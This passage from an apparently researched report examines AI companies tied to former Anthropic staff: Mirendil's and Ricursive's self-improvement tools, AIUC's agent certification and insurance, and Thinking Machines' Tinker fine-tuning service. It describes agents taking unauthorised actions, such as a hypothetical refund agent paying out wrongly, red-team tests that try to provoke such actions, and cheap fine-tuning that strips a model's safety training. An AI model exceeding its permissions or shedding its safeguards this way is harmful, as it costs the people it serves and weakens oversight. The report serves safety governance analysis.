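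The founders' reply is also more convincing for Mirendil's own work than for its customers'. Inside the company, an expert can at least check the important results, although nobody can read everything that hundreds of agents write over several days. Customers decide for themselves how closely to check, so Mirendil would have to provide some of the supervision by setting rules on what they may build and detecting violations. It could enforce those rules because it runs Lor and can cut off customers' access. Ricursive gave up that option with Ripple when it released the weights.

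A compromise would be to offer the tools freely for narrow scientific models and require more checks for large general-purpose ones. This would keep most of the benefits for science, but it would disappoint anyone who mainly wants to break the big labs' hold on frontier AI, since that hold matters most for general-purpose models.

### The commitments the two companies have made

Neither Ricursive's launch page for Ripple nor Mirendil's November funding announcement identifies the company as a public benefit corporation or mentions outsiders with a say over its board. Ricursive's full name ends in "Inc.", but a public benefit corporation can use that ending too. The companies' charters would show whether either is a public benefit corporation.

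Neither document mentions a written safety policy. A policy like Anthropic's RSP would fit Mirendil well, since the RSP treats automated AI research as one of the abilities that are a reason for stronger safeguards. Ricursive would need a narrower policy, mainly a rule about what it must test before releasing weights.

It is reasonable to expect more safety test results from Ricursive, because its model, Ripple, is publicly available. Ripple's launch page covers cost, architecture and coding performance in some detail but describes no safety tests. Companies more usually describe these in a model card, so the omission is only weak evidence about what testing Ricursive did. The most useful result would be whether Ripple helps with cyberattacks, since its main strength is as a coding agent. Mirendil had not released Fern to the public by mid-November, so it had less reason to publish a system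 card. But it says it uses Lor every day, so it could already report how often Lor's agents do things their users did not want.

Both companies' stated aims are mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Mirhoseini hopes that people will share the value of highly capable AI widely if they are "careful about it". Goldie says, more specifically, that Ricursive does not want to train on customers' chip designs and will keep each customer's data separate. This protects trade secrets but has little to do with the dangers of self-improvement. Mirendil's founders come closer to addressing those dangers when they say that people can supervise the self-improvement loop, but they have not said who would supervise it or what would make them stop.

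## AIUC and Thinking Machines Lab: insurance for AI agents and customisable models

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is the only company covered here whose main product is safety. It tests other companies' AI agents, certifies those that pass and arranges insurance for the harm they may still cause.

AIUC's chief executive and co-founder, Rune Kvist, was Anthropic's first product and go-to-market hire in 2022 (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). Goldman does not report when or why Kvist left, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Policy when he did. The idea for AIUC may owe as much to another co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, who led insurance work at McKinsey and was chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that has evaluated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The third co-founder, Brandon Wang, previously started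 a consumer underwriting business.

In July 2025, seven months before Anthropic weakened its promise on pausing, Kvist told Goldman why he thinks AIUC is needed. He said that regulation is "hard to get right", but that leaving safety to the AI companies doesn't work either, because they were already walking back their voluntary commitments. Insurance is meant to be a third option, under which a company that drops a safeguard pays more for its cover.

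### From test to claim

AIUC's standard for agents, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and data privacy. Kvist compares it to SOC 2, the security report that software vendors show to corporate customers. Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC runs technical tests every quarter between annual audits.

In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the company gives the hypothetical example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund or use the wrong payment tool. Combined with the certification steps in Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, the process would look roughly like this:

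1. The vendor defines which product the audit will cover.
2. It provides evidence that the agent can use only approved tools, that its transactions have limits and that the system records every tool call. It can also require human approval for sensitive actions.
3. Testers try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its role. The vendor fixes the problems they find.
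4. The vendor receives a final report and a certificate.
5. Insurers use the results to decide what cover to offer and at what price.

The voice AI company ElevenLabs was the first to get through all five steps. In February 2026 it announced a policy for its voice agents, which had gone through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories (ElevenLabs, 2026). The policy covers financial losses from hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). The announcement omits the premium, the insurers' names and the number of tests the agents failed.

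We found no public report of a claim on such a policy, so the following example is hypothetical. Suppose the refund agent pays $200,000 to people who were owed nothing, and the shop using it demands the money from the vendor. The vendor would claim on its policy. The insurer would presumably check the tool-call records to see what happened and whether the vendor had raised the refund limit since the audit. LawAI points out that insurers can refuse some claims, so a vendor that quietly removed a safeguard might have to pay the $200,000 itself.

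### Why insurers' prices might make companies careful

An insurer that knows the risks will charge roughly

premium = p × L + costs and profit

where p is the yearly chance of a loss and L is its size. If a refund limit cuts the chance of a $2 million loss from 5% to 2%, the premium can fall by 0.03 × $2 million = $60,000 a year. The vendor then saves money by adding the limit, as long as it costs less than that. If the insurer charged everyone the same, insurance would make vendors less careful, because someone else would pay for their mistakes.

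The founders' main evidence is historical. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe how Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company encouraged building in brick, and how insurers funded the laboratory that tested early electrical products. They also credit the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile driven over the 20th century. But insurers founded the institute in 1959, so it can only have helped with the later part, alongside seat-belt laws and better roads.

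Their more recent example is closer to AIUC's business. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers of its Copilot tools against copyright claims, and within months OpenAI, Adobe and others offered similar protection. Smaller vendors could not credibly promise this on their own, so they bought insurance, and to get it they had to adopt the safeguards insurers required. This works as long as customers insist on cover, which they may do more often now that standard business policies increasingly exclude AI. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* that the insurer Cowbell launched a separate policy in November 2026 for smaller companies that use AI agents.

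### Too little data and losses that are too large

To price a policy correctly, an insurer needs to know how often agents fail and how much each failure costs. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* treats the lack of such data as the first problem to fix. Trout and colleagues themselves say there are no good risk models for the most advanced AI. To address this, AIUC generates data by attacking agents in tests, an approach its founders discuss in The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*.

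Testing helps insurers estimate risk, but even thousands of tests leave considerable uncertainty. If ElevenLabs' agents had passed all 5,835 tests, the true failure rate in similar situations could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ 5,835, or about 1 in 1,900. ElevenLabs hosts more than three million agents, so if each had one conversation a day, that rate would produce more than 1,500 failures daily. The real figure is probably much lower, since most callers aren't trying to break the agent. But an insurer can't tell from the tests alone how much lower it is, or what a failure would cost. Insurers will eventually learn both from claims, though agents may have changed a lot by then. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published by GovAI, warns that agents' capabilities appear to be growing faster than their reliability.

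Very large losses are a harder problem, especially when many customers suffer them at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 vendors, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. If the failures are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in a typical year and almost never more than $20 million. If all the agents run on the same model and fail together, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. AIUC recognises this danger and recommends that banks and regulators track how many institutions depend on the same model.

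AIUC's policies cover losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. Kvist's model for covering much larger losses is the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents. In Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For*, he calls the Act's combination of $16 billion in private cover and a government backstop "the blueprint". CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop for AI.

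A government backstop would help compensate victims, but it could weaken the incentive AIUC is counting on, because if the backstop is free, neither the insurer nor the AI company pays for the risk of causing the worst losses. A fee based on each company's risk would fix this in principle, but someone would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. And no payment would make up for the worst disasters. So insurance seems well suited to bad refunds and leaked records, but much less suited to the catastrophic risks Anthropic's RSP addresses.

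### Who pays the auditor

Kvist told Goldman that AI needs independent testing: "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies." AIUC's own independence is open to question. As Zeltser points out, AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Outside auditors collect the evidence and write the reports, but AIUC accredits them. The vendor chooses which auditor to use, so an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

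Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies inflated the ratings of companies that paid them. Kvist also cites Moody's in 2008 as an example of how private companies can fail at governance. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes the same objection to several regulatory frameworks under which AI developers would typically pick and pay their certifiers, including a pilot that Connecticut has already enacted. It proposes mandatory insurance instead.

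AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if agents they had certified caused losses. The credit rating agencies had no comparable stake in the bonds they rated, so this is a good answer if AIUC bears a substantial share of each loss. But established insurers back the policies, and AIUC has not said publicly how it and the insurers divide the losses. If the insurers bear nearly all of them, AIUC mostly risks its reputation, as the rating agencies did. The insurers would still have a reason to check AIUC's work, but they would need the expertise to do so.

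The vendor also has a lot of control over what the certificate means. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and with which tools. AIUC could easily fix part of this by adding the definition it proposed in its submission to the Financial Stability Board.

### AIUC in late 2026

In July 2025, AIUC announced a $15 million seed round led by the investor Nat Friedman, with Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann also taking part. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, reports that the company had raised $40 million by September 2026, but does not make clear whether that is the total or a new round. Neely describes the company's premise as being that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage, four times the most its policies were said to cover at launch. Besides ElevenLabs, Intercom, which makes customer service software, has announced an AIUC-1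 certificate.

AIUC does not train frontier models, so there is little reason to expect a system card or an RSP from it. Its main safety commitment is the standard, which applies to its customers. AIUC's own equivalent would be to publish how many agents fail its tests, how often certified agents lead to claims and how much of each loss it pays.

### Thinking Machines Lab

John Schulman has the weakest link to Anthropic of the people covered here. He co-founded OpenAI and left it for Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted "to deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work. He said he was not leaving because OpenAI failed to support alignment research. About five months later he left Anthropic and became chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, the company led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. We have not confirmed his own reason for leaving Anthropic.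 Press accounts often call him a co-founder of Thinking Machines, but we have not confirmed that the company does.

Schulman was at Anthropic when version 2.0 of the RSP replaced the original, so he worked under the stricter promise on pausing. But he had spent almost nine years at OpenAI, and several of his new colleagues had also worked there for shorter periods. Any safety practice at Thinking Machines is at least as likely to have come from OpenAI as from Anthropic.

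Thinking Machines is a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic. In its safety statement, it promises to prevent misuse of its models while leaving users as much freedom as possible, to share what it learns about building safe systems, and to help outside alignment researchers by releasing code, data and model specifications. The statement sets no capability level at which the company would add safeguards or stop. The promise to share is closer to Amodei's "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's safety methods, than to the RSP.

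The company's first product, Tinker, lets customers adapt open-weight models without running the hardware. The customer writes the training program and chooses the data, and Tinker does the computing on the company's machines. It uses a method called LoRA, which leaves the model's original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. In its simplest form,

new weights = W + BA

where W is a large grid of the model's original numbers, and B and A are two much thinner grids. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin grids are 32 wide, the customer trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Many customers can therefore share one copy of the original model, which keeps the price down.

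Cheap customisation also lets people remove a model's safeguards at little cost. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20.

Thinking Machines can cut off customers who misuse Tinker, as Mirendil can with Lor, but it can't cut off people who download Inkling, its family of open-weight models. The company released safety tests with Inkling, whereas Ricursive's launch page for its rival model, Ripple-65B, describes none. The most informative test of a model that anyone can retrain would be to fine-tune it for a harmful purpose, perhaps using Tinker, and measure what it can then do. We have not established whether the Inkling tests included this.

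### Other possible cases

Core Automation and Preference Model may also belong on the list, but we have not confirmed that a founder of either worked at Anthropic. We also have not confirmed any further cases among companies working on security, biology, training environments or interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models).
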